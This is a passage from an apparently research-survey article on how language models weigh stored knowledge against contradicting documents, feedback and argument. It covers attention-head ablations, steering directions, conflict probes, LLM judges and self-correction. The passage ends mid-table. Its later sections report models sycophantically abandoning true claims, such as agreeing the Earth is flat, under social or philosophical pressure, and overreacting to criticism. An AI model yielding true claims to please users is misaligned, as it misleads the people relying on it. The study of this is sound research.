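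This probability is above one half whenever p is greater than d, so the model should follow whichever source is more reliable. Suppose a reference work that is right 95 per cent of the time contradicts the model's answer. If the model's confidence in its answer was 90 per cent, that answer now has only a 32 per cent chance of being right. If its confidence was 99 per cent, the chance is 84 per cent. If the contradiction comes instead from an anonymous post that is right 60 per cent of the time, a model with 90 per cent confidence should keep its answer, which has an 86 per cent chance of being right.

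For facts that change, p should fall as time passes. Suppose a model is 98 per cent sure who held an office at its knowledge cutoff, and then reads a document, 90 per cent reliable, that names someone else. If it reads the document at the cutoff, the stored name has an 84 per cent chance of being right. If such offices change hands every five years on average, the chance that the same person is still there 18 months later is about 74 per cent, which lowers p to 0.73. The stored name then has only a 23 per cent chance of being right. The model should therefore keep the stored name at the cutoff but accept the document's name 18 months later, even though its weights and the document's quality are the same. Augenstein's group found that models resist correction more on facts that change, when they should resist it less.

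How much resistance is useful also depends on how often documents are wrong. Based roughly on the ClashEval rates, if the document is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, Claude Opus would make about 11 or 12 errors and GPT-4o about 13, while a system that always copied the document would make 5. If only half the documents are right, Claude Opus would make about 26 errors, GPT-4o about 38 or 39, and the copying system 50. A model that searches a hospital's approved guidelines should therefore be less resistant to documents than one that searches the open web.

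Wu and colleagues tried to make resistance more selective by comparing a model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. Because models are nearly always confident when they have a document, the researchers adjusted for this and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. The model gave up right answers for false ones about two thirds less often, but it also rejected true documents about four times as often.

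## Where inside the network the conflict is settled

Changing the instruction can bring back a model's stored answer while the contradicting document is still in its context, so the network must be able to produce either answer with the same document present. A separate evaluator may compare the two answers and reject one, or the model may give whichever answer ends up with the higher score, without any such comparison.

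The residual stream is the list of numbers that a model keeps for each word, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each layer has many attention heads, which are small units that read the residual stream at earlier words and write to it at the current word.

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Some later heads bring Warsaw from the word "Poland" to the last position in the prompt, as in the earlier example of Peru, and others copy London there from the false sentence. All of them add to the same residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds between the words:

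log [P(London) / P(Warsaw)] = score(London) − score(Warsaw)

Apart from a rescaling step, each score is a sum of contributions from the heads and other components, so researchers can calculate how much each one raises or lowers the scores for London and Warsaw. The sum doesn't require a step that checks whether London is a sensible answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues used each layer's residual stream to calculate the scores the two answers would get if the network stopped there. In all four model families they studied, the scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

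Some behaviour looks more like interference than judgement. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Sitao Cheng and colleagues (2024), in which six models abandoned their stored answers in over 60 per cent of cases when given a passage first, whether or not it was relevant. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, contains no evidence about who directed a film, so a process that weighed evidence would have no reason to drop the director's name.

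### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) measured the contributions of all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, using prompts like the one about Poland. They found "memory heads" that consistently favoured the stored capital and "in-context heads" that favoured the capital in the prompt. They then multiplied the output of one head at a time by a chosen factor.

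The unmodified model gave the stored capital in 43 per cent of 62,992 prompts and the prompt's capital in 26 per cent. Multiplying one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 reduced the share of stored answers to 4 per cent and raised the share of answers from the prompt to 86.2 per cent. Shifting the model towards stored answers was much harder, as strengthening the same head raised their share only to about 50 per cent.

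A negative factor reverses a head's contribution rather than just removing it, so a head that had raised the score of Warsaw now lowers it. The experiment therefore shows that this head helps produce the stored capital, but not that it selects between sources. Its weights mostly favour geographical words. On a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a product, the same change failed, making both kinds of answer less common and invalid answers more common.

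Before either change, the model was more likely to give the correct capital despite a false sentence if its training text mentioned the country often. Reversing the memory head removed this pattern, but strengthening an in-context head did not. At least in this model, a false sentence seems less likely to override a well-known fact because recall adds more to that fact's score, and no separate process seems needed to protect it.

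Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, proposed more generally that conflict arises where information from memory meets information from the context. They scored every head by its importance to the answer from each source, and called the top 5 per cent on each list memory heads and context heads. The two groups brought different information to the last position, and Jin and colleagues suggested that their roles were mutually exclusive. Ortu and colleagues (2024) also identified heads that promoted each answer. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, note that neither Yu's nor Ortu's interventions gave much control in both directions, and that removing the heads selected by Jin's method worked better.

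If these groups of heads were fixed, a researcher could weaken recall without affecting the model's use of documents, or the reverse. The network would then have separate parts to repair under the two-factor account, although the context heads would supply evidence rather than evaluate it.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether attention heads keep their roles when the evidence changes. They asked Gemma about capitals, giving it either one false sentence or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. The table shows how many percentage points each answer's probability changed when they switched off a head. It covers the four heads whose removal most favoured the context's answer when Gemma was given only the sentence.

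| Head | Context's answer, one false sentence | Context's answer, supporting paragraph | Stored answer, one false sentence | Stored answer, supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 | −3 | −3 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 | −8 | +9 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 | −3 | +7 |

When the context is a single sentence, removing the last two heads makes the context's answer more likely, so they look like memory heads. But when the context is a paragraph, removing them makes the stored answer more likely, so they look like context heads. A head's effect depends on what earlier layers have already written to the residual stream, and a longer passage changes what they write.

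The effects of switching off different heads can also interfere with one another. In the paragraph condition, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and switching off three heads raised it to 0.24. Switching off ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each of the ten had helped when switched off alone.

This undermines the idea of two fixed sets of parts, but some heads still behave consistently. Li and colleagues built a method that uses only heads whose effect has the same direction whether the prompt contains no conflict, a false sentence or a supporting paragraph. It records those heads' outputs in one run of the model, then adds scaled copies of them in a second run. This almost completely reversed the preference for the context's answer, even with paragraphs. So researchers can control which source the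 model follows without finding parts that serve only one source. In a simplified mathematical model, Li and colleagues also showed that ordinary training encourages heads to contribute to both the memorized answer and the context's answer.

The same method can switch a model between two conflicting claims that are both in its weights. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports success rates from 84 per cent in Qwen3-4B to 99 per cent in OPT-2.7B on SynWikiBio, a set of artificial conflicts. Real-world conflicts were harder, because nobody controlled how often each claim occurred in training and fewer heads were decisive.

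Each layer's feed-forward block is also involved. It processes each word's numbers separately and holds much of what the model has learned. Jeripity Venkata describes two ways a model can fail to use a document. Heads may lose the text they should copy, or feed-forward blocks may recall the stored claim so strongly that it overwrites the text. Either failure would look from outside like a refusal to accept evidence, though in neither case has the model weighed the evidence badly. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar division between attention and feed-forward blocks in models that also process images, with attention favouring what was in the picture and feed-forward blocks what the model had learned.

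### A switch between memory and context

Minder and colleagues came closest to finding a separate process for choosing between answers. They reasoned that a model must extract one answer from its weights and another from the context, and decide which to give. To isolate the decision, they kept the question and the false statement the same and changed only the instruction, which told the model either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B until it followed both instructions reliably.

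They then copied attention outputs from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying those from layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the context's answer became probable only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seemed to pass on the choice of source, and later layers seemed to retrieve that source's answer.

The choice fitted into a single direction in the residual stream at layer 16. If h is the residual stream at the last word and u is that direction, with length 1, the intervention is

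h′ = h − (u · h)u + ku

The middle term removes h's existing component along u, and the last term adds a chosen amount k. With k = 6 the model should answer from the context, and with k = −6 from its weights. When the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set k by hand, the model gave both required answers for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 95 per cent with written instructions. The same direction worked for 73 per cent of questions in the ordinary instruction-following version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B had similar directions of their own.

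This is good evidence that choosing a source can be separate from recalling an answer. It is weaker evidence for an evaluator, because the experiments varied the instructions in the prompt and not the quality of the document. An evaluator would have to set the switch itself, towards the context for a reliable source and towards memory for a poor one. Minder and colleagues leave that kind of automatic adjustment to future work. They also found that models followed the context best when they could copy the answer directly. Models found it harder to use a false step, such as 5 + 1 = 8, within a longer sum than to use a false answer to the whole sum.

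### Detecting a conflict without acting on it

A model has to detect a contradiction before it can weigh it. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted its stored answers. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of passage apart from the residual stream at the last position before the answer. The probes did no better than chance in the earliest layers. Their accuracy rose above chance around layer 8 and peaked at about 90 per cent around layer 14.

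Other probes predicted which answer the model would give, and they improved until layer 16, the same depth at which Minder and colleagues found their switch in a closely related model. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model chooses an answer after it detects the conflict. That order is consistent with the choice depending on the detected conflict, but does not show that it did. The main test also used passages in which software had swapped names, so a probe could have learned to spot altered text instead of disagreement with the model's memory.

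In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), the follow-up to this study, the signal again appeared in the middle layers of two other models and faded in later layers. The signal may not respond to every kind of contradiction. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested whether probes trained on conflicts in question answering worked on computer code, and vice versa. The results suggested that models have no strong, simple signal for conflict in general, although one began to appear as models got larger. Probes transferred better between more similar tasks. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), probes trained on edited facts also worked on retrieved documents.

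A model can answer badly even when probes can detect the conflict in its internal activations. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied documents that contradicted each other rather than the model's memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes separated most kinds of conflict from consistent text with an AUC above 0.85. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random conflict above a random non-conflict, so guessing gives 0.5.) Conflicts between claims from different dates were detectable especially early in the network, yet the model answered only 19.5 per cent of the questions about them correctly.

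Part of the reason was the order of the documents. When Llama summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the measured influence on the summary, about twice an equal share. Yang and colleagues then shifted the model's internal activity towards the average of the activity each document produced when shown alone, and accuracy on the dated claims rose to 38.7 per cent. Much of the failure therefore occurred when the model combined the documents, after it had processed the information that distinguished them.

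*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes an even larger gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action. That figure is misleading, because an AUC measures ranking, not detection rate. Still, the model missed more than half of the hazards, so it clearly made poor use of information that a simple classifier could find.

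Whether this counts as failed evaluation depends on whether the model can use the information. A component can matter to a task, and information can be readable from it, without the component having the role that this suggests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), switching off a group of attention heads in Qwen damaged its arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the main head's activity in the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. If that head held the instruction to add, moving its activity from an addition problem to a subtraction problem should have made the model add. The answer from the addition problem did become more likely, but a control transfer that did not change the operation had a slightly larger effect.

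Some patients with prosopagnosia show a skin response to faces they cannot name. It would be odd to accuse them of ignoring evidence, because the information never reaches the process that names people. Similarly, a conflict that only a researcher's probe can find may be inaccessible to the process that determines a model's answer.

The flagged adoption that Luo and colleagues observed is a clearer failure, because a model that has written down the conflict has it available for later computation. Their account of silent adoption, in which the model never registers the conflict, is less secure. They examined only what the models wrote, and the probe studies show that an internal signal of the conflict can exist without any written mention.

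Even a usable conflict signal would only begin the evaluation, because it does not indicate whether the document or the model's stored claim is wrong. A model would over-yield if it accepted the document in every conflict, and resist if it always kept its stored claim.

### Context and steering as a sum

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) described the competition with a formula in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, but left open which components carry it out. They proposed that examples in the context add evidence for a hypothesis, while steering changes how probable the hypothesis is before any evidence. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction.

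For a hypothesis c and a context x containing N examples that support it, their model is

log [P(c | x) / P(not c | x)] = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and a is how much each unit of steering shifts the log odds. The last term represents the evidence, where γ sets its weight and a positive α means each further example adds less than the one before.

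To test this, they gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, and asked whether it would say a new statement. Half the statements called for "yes" and half for "no", so a general bias towards one word could not produce the result. They varied the number of examples and the strength of steering together. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The predictions were as accurate for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona.

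Adding a fixed amount to the log odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on where it starts, so the effect is easy to misread in percentages. The next table uses invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, with steering that adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
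| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The first 16 examples raise the probability by 12 percentage points without steering and by 48 with it. The steered model appears to respond four times as strongly to evidence, but the examples add exactly 4 to the log odds in both cases. Correcting a stored claim and then measuring resistance in percentage points could therefore make the model's evaluation of evidence seem to improve when it has not.

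In this formula, correcting a stored claim would change b, and improving evaluation would change γ or α. Changing b shifts the log odds by the same amount however much evidence there is, whereas changing γ or α has no effect without evidence and usually a growing one as evidence accumulates. Bigelow and colleagues could fit one γ and one α across many steering strengths, which suggests that the prior can change while the weight of evidence stays the same. They did not try to change the weight of evidence alone, so their result does not show whether that weight can change while the prior stays the same.

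It is also limited as a guide to repair. Very strong steering pushed the model's answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini. The final scores are sums, but later layers depend on the output of earlier ones, so the effects of two interventions need not add up. They did when Bigelow's group steered one layer by moderate amounts, but not when Li and colleagues switched off ten heads.

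The formula was also tested on personas and relabelled sentiments, not on facts that a document contradicts. Its two hypotheses don't include the possibility that the document is fake. Under the formula, enough examples will overcome any prior as long as γ is positive and α is below 1. But in the worked example of the date, no number of similar articles would have been enough, because forgery explained them equally well. If a model resisted for that reason, its γ would appear to have fallen almost to zero, even if it was weighing the articles correctly.

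## How models revise an answer after feedback, argument or self-review

Most tests of knowledge conflict record a model's single answer after it reads one document. In ordinary use, people also tell the model that it is wrong, explain why and ask it to try again, and the model may reread its own work. It therefore has repeated chances to abandon a wrong answer or a right one.

### Repeated feedback from a model that knows the answer

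Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how far models improve when the feedback is almost ideal. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini compared it with the correct answer, and with a full worked solution where the question set had one, and wrote an explanation of the mistake. The solver then tried again with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed not to reveal the correct answer, and software masked the answer if it appeared anyway.

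The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. They worked on nine tasks: two mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two trivia benchmarks (TriviaQA and PopQA), two broad multiple-choice exams (MMLU and MMLU Pro), difficult science questions (GPQA), multiplication of five-digit numbers, and the same multiplication in base 16.

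Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final level with the accuracy of an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 per cent below this ideal on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model solved more than 20 per cent of the base-16 problems. Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, solved 73.3 per cent of the AIME problems with it, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

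Another model, o4-mini, classified the questions that Claude had still not solved after the last round. Its labels matched those of human annotators 96 per cent of the time.

| Task | Claude 3.7: did not use good feedback (%) | Claude 3.7: feedback was poor (%) | With extended reasoning: did not use good feedback (%) | With extended reasoning: feedback was poor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |
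| GPQA | 100 | 0 | 85.7 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Some of these percentages may come from very few questions, since six out of seven is 85.7% and one out of seven is 14.3%. Jiang and colleagues call the failures to use good feedback "feedback resistance", but the label covers both resistance to the feedback and failure to generate a correct answer. Because the feedback withheld the answer, a solver could accept that it was wrong and still be unable to find the right one.

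The multiple-choice exams provide better evidence of resistance. MMLU has four options, so a solver that knew nothing about the subject would still be right by its fourth attempt if it crossed off each rejected option. But the solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options. The researchers also tried to prevent repetition by drawing 25 answers in each round and discarding those that had already proved wrong. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. Part of the original gap therefore came from models repeating rejected answers, and much of the rest may have come from their inability to produce the right one.

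The study ruled out several explanations for the failures. Overconfidence did not explain them, because the probability that the two Llama 4 models gave to their first answers in five-digit multiplication predicted neither their final accuracy nor how much they improved. Familiarity did not explain them either, as Llama 3.3's results on PopQA showed no consistent relationship with the popularity of the people and works in the questions. The number of reasoning steps had little effect. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions were not simply too hard. In the document experiments, by contrast, confidence and popularity both made models more likely to keep their answers. The difference might arise because a document contains a replacement answer that competes directly with the stored one, whereas this feedback gave only reasons to drop an answer. Jiang and colleagues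 leave the cause open.

### Feedback from users

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much feedback adds to what a model can repair unaided. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model write four flawed versions of each, one for each type of error. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account. A model then revised the flawed answer, given either feedback or only a request to improve it. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 complaints from users in real conversations.

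| Model making the revision | Source of the errors | Fixed without feedback (%) | Fixed with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 70 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversations | 26 | 53 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded whether each revision fixed the error. Its grades agreed well with human grades for the planted errors but poorly for the real ones, so the results in the last two rows are less certain.

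These gains are compatible with the plateau that Jiang and colleagues found, because the two studies used different kinds of errors. Jiang's solvers received feedback only on questions they had already failed. In the other study, the errors were small faults planted in answers another model had written, and Gemini could fix most of them without help. Feedback probably works well when it points to a repair the model can make.

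Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models are poor at recognising these repairs. They selected pairs of revisions in which only the version made with feedback had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. For planted errors, it chose the repaired version 80.9 per cent of the time when Qwen had made the revisions and 54.6 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash had. For real complaints, the figures were 54 and 34 per cent. (A verdict of a tie counted as a failure.)

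Another test, in which Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, bears on whether generation and evaluation are separate processes. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2 per cent when it had needed feedback. If the two processes were fully independent, a model's ability to make a repair should not predict its ability to recognise one. But some errors are harder to notice than others, which would produce the same link between the two abilities even if the processes were separate.

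### Grading against a reference answer

Researchers often use a language model as a judge that marks answers against a reference answer. The judge only has to check whether an answer matches the reference, not whether the reference is right. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, showed that a judge's stored claims still affect its marks. They replaced the correct reference with a false one, either a random answer of the same type or a plausible wrong answer. They then asked 13 models to mark two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement.

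The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct marks there.

| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 95.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.1 |

A judge that ignored the false reference and marked from memory would get every mark wrong, because it would accept the original answer and reject the new one. A judge that rejected both answers would get half the marks right. GPT-4o scored 49.8 per cent, close to the second judge's score, and Lee and colleagues found that the most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

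Judges lost almost no accuracy when the replacement was a wrong answer they already believed. This shows that they understood the task and that the conflict with their stored claims caused the errors. Replacing a person's name with a famous name caused more errors than using an obscure one. Judges followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts than on permanent ones, which is sensible and the reverse of what Augenstein's group found with documents.

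A firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets, so not all capable judges have this fault. Rejecting a false reference also does not mean that a judge has a false belief. The practical danger is that a judge with outdated information will mark a correct new answer as wrong.

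### Errors in a model's own text

When Xu's group asked models to reconsider their confident errors, it was hard to tell whether a model that kept its answer lacked the right one or had failed to look for it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, addressed this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appeared in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model could continue from there. The measure is

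blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 per cent means that the model recovers from an error in its own reply as often as from the same error in the user's message, and 100 per cent means that it never recovers from the error in its own reply. The average for 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5 per cent. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97.1 per cent, so it recovered from errors in its own reply only about 3 per cent as often as from the same errors in the user's message.

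The models could usually find these errors once they started checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent, and raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent with its reasoning mode off. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some handled errors in their own replies better than errors from other sources. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while typical examples in two large reasoning sets contain 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent.

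The 64.5 per cent average comes from injected errors, so it does not measure how often models overlook their own mistakes in practice. When mistakes the models had made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The rest may have involved things they did not know. The injected errors still show that a model can have a working check and not use it. Counting only uncorrected answers would not distinguish an unused check from a faulty one.

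A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Their confidence estimates were more accurate when their own answers were presented as the user's.

A model might favour its own answers because it retains a record of producing them, or just because they appear in its part of the conversation. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish words they generated from words they were given. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell something perceived from something imagined, and psychologists associate its failure with hallucinations and delusions. Six Gemma 3 and Llama models either received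 a pair of words and repeated the second, or received one word and generated the second themselves. They then reported whether the second word had been given or generated.

When asked immediately, every model recognised all of its own words. When asked after a whole block of word pairs, with no feedback on earlier answers, the models correctly identified the source of 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own. This task was harder than recognising who wrote a message, because the models had repeated the user's words in their own replies. Even so, the result suggests that these models do not reliably remember having produced something. In Tsui's tests, an error the model had never written became hard to correct simply because it appeared in the model's reply.

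### Advice for and against an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured how much models favour their own first answers and how they react to criticism. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the probability given to each option. The models then received advice from a fictitious second language model and were told how often that adviser was right. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model could see its first answer in half the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx".

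Under the earlier rule for a document that contradicts a stored claim, the model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. If the model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 63 per cent.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, switched much too readily when it could not see its first answer. When the adviser was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance on a two-option question, the model still switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77 per cent. That threshold rose to 92 and 96 per cent with advisers that were right 60 and 70 per cent of the time. In each case, it should have equalled the adviser's accuracy. On average, opposing advice reduced the model's confidence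 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice raised it only 1.1 times as much.

Seeing its first answer made the model overconfident by about 21 percentage points when it received no advice, although the answer contained no new information. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer 39.2 per cent of the time if it could see its first answer and 85.0 per cent if it could not. After the researchers allowed for the added confidence from seeing the first answer, opposing advice still had about twice the effect it should have had.

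Further experiments narrowed down the cause. When the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another language model, the preference for it disappeared. The model was also not just copying. In a task about which of two numbers was even, it usually changed a visible answer that the researchers had replaced with a wrong one. The preference was equally strong for invented cities whose latitudes were all in the context, so it did not depend on a conflict between context and weights. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured their visible answers, and GPT-4o overreacted to opposing advice. (The researchers could not check this in o1-preview, because they had no access to its probabilities.)

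In these experiments, the same model could look stubborn or suggestible depending on whether it was shown its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to criticism, but they did not test this.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to its words better reflect whether the answer is correct. A test of belief updating that relies on stated percentages may therefore measure changes in commitment.

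### Belief updating in other tasks

Overreaction to opposing advice does not mean that models overreact to all evidence. Economists often describe both kinds of error with a formula that David Grether introduced:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^r × (likelihood ratio)^t

Bayes' theorem is the case in which r and t are both 1. A reasoner with t above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with t below 1 underreacts. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide over three rounds of evidence whether to convict a defendant, sometimes following a prescribed updating rule. Large models could overreact or underreact when the rule required it, but their ability to imitate a bias is little evidence of which bias they have by default.

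In the same experiments, the probability of conviction fell sharply when strong evidence came first and weak evidence followed. This is a clearer departure from Bayes' theorem, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied in any order and so the order of the evidence should not affect the final verdict. Larger and more capable models may make fewer such errors. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), their updates were closer to what the theorem requires, at least among models that had not been fine-tuned into assistants.

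To compare models that start from different priors, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures the total effect of k pieces of evidence as

weight of evidence = s × [logit(p_k) − logit(p_0)] × 10 / ln 10

Here p_0 is the model's probability for a hypothesis before seeing any evidence, p_k is its probability afterwards, and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. The sign s is +1 if the hypothesis is true and −1 if it is false, so a positive result means the evidence moved the model towards the truth. The unit is the deciban, and 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10.

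Two models that give a claim the same prior probability may have good reason to respond differently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a coin to separate what a model believes from how much weight it gives to evidence. The model reads a line about the coin, such as a record of earlier tosses, then sees 8, 16 or 32 new tosses and predicts the next one. Suppose one record has 3 heads in 4 tosses and another has 30 in 40. Someone who goes by the proportion would expect heads 75 per cent of the time in both cases. If 16 new tosses then include only 4 heads, the estimate falls to 35 per cent with the short record and 61 per cent with the long one. Someone with the long record would still bet on heads, but only because more evidence supports the original estimate. A model that learned a claim from thousands of documents is in a similar position to the person with the long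 record. Anyone who measured only the model's current confidence would mistake justified resistance for a fault.

### Giving up true claims without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether there are any claims that language models won't abandon under pressure. They used five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each 20-turn conversation, the user appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a language model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never gave evidence against the claim.

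All eight models available in October 2025 eventually gave in, typically after three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted longer and often rejected appeals to friendship, but they gave in to philosophical arguments. A model would concede that its confidence was only a product of its training, then treat that as a reason to doubt the claim it had been defending.

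Sokol and colleagues observed that the models kept their answers while they could rebut the arguments against them and changed their answers when they ran out of rebuttals. This is a poor way to weigh an argument. Someone who can't find the flaw in a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 should still conclude that the proof has one, because a hidden mistake is far more likely than arithmetic being wrong.

The test is very strict, however, because a model failed if it gave up the true claim, or even suspended judgement, in any one of five runs. If a model did so at random in 1 per cent of its replies, independently each time, it would have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in the 100 replies that five runs of 20 turns contain. The study therefore shows that every model can give up a true claim without evidence, but not how often this happens. It also did not test people with the same script.

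*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that merely asking Claude "Are you sure?" often made it abandon the price it had recommended and adopt one suggested to it, even an implausible one. ChatGPT was more cautious, which was better because the question contains almost no evidence.

### Resistance and over-yielding as one fault

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to measure both faults together. Let the hit rate H be the proportion of wrong claims that a model gives up when it sees good evidence against them. Let the false-alarm rate F be the proportion of right claims that it gives up when it sees bad evidence against them. Resistance is then 1 − H, and over-yielding is F. Two further numbers describe the model's behaviour:

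discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the model changes its answer equally often in response to good and bad evidence. The higher c is, the less readily the model changes its answer.

A model that discriminates poorly between good and bad evidence (a low d′) must reject too much good evidence, accept too much bad evidence, or do some of both. With a d′ of 1, it can accept 90 per cent of good evidence only if it also accepts 61 per cent of bad evidence. If it accepts only 10 per cent of bad evidence, it will accept only 39 per cent of the good. With a d′ of 3, it could accept 90 per cent of good evidence and only 4 per cent of bad. Poor discrimination can therefore cause either resistance or over-yielding, depending on the model's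 threshold for accepting evidence.

ClashEval, by Wu and colleagues, tested models with true and false documents, so its results allow a rough calculation. Here, H is the rate at which models followed a true document when their own answer was wrong, and F is the rate at which they followed a false document when their own answer was right.

| Model | H (%) | F (%) | d′ | c |
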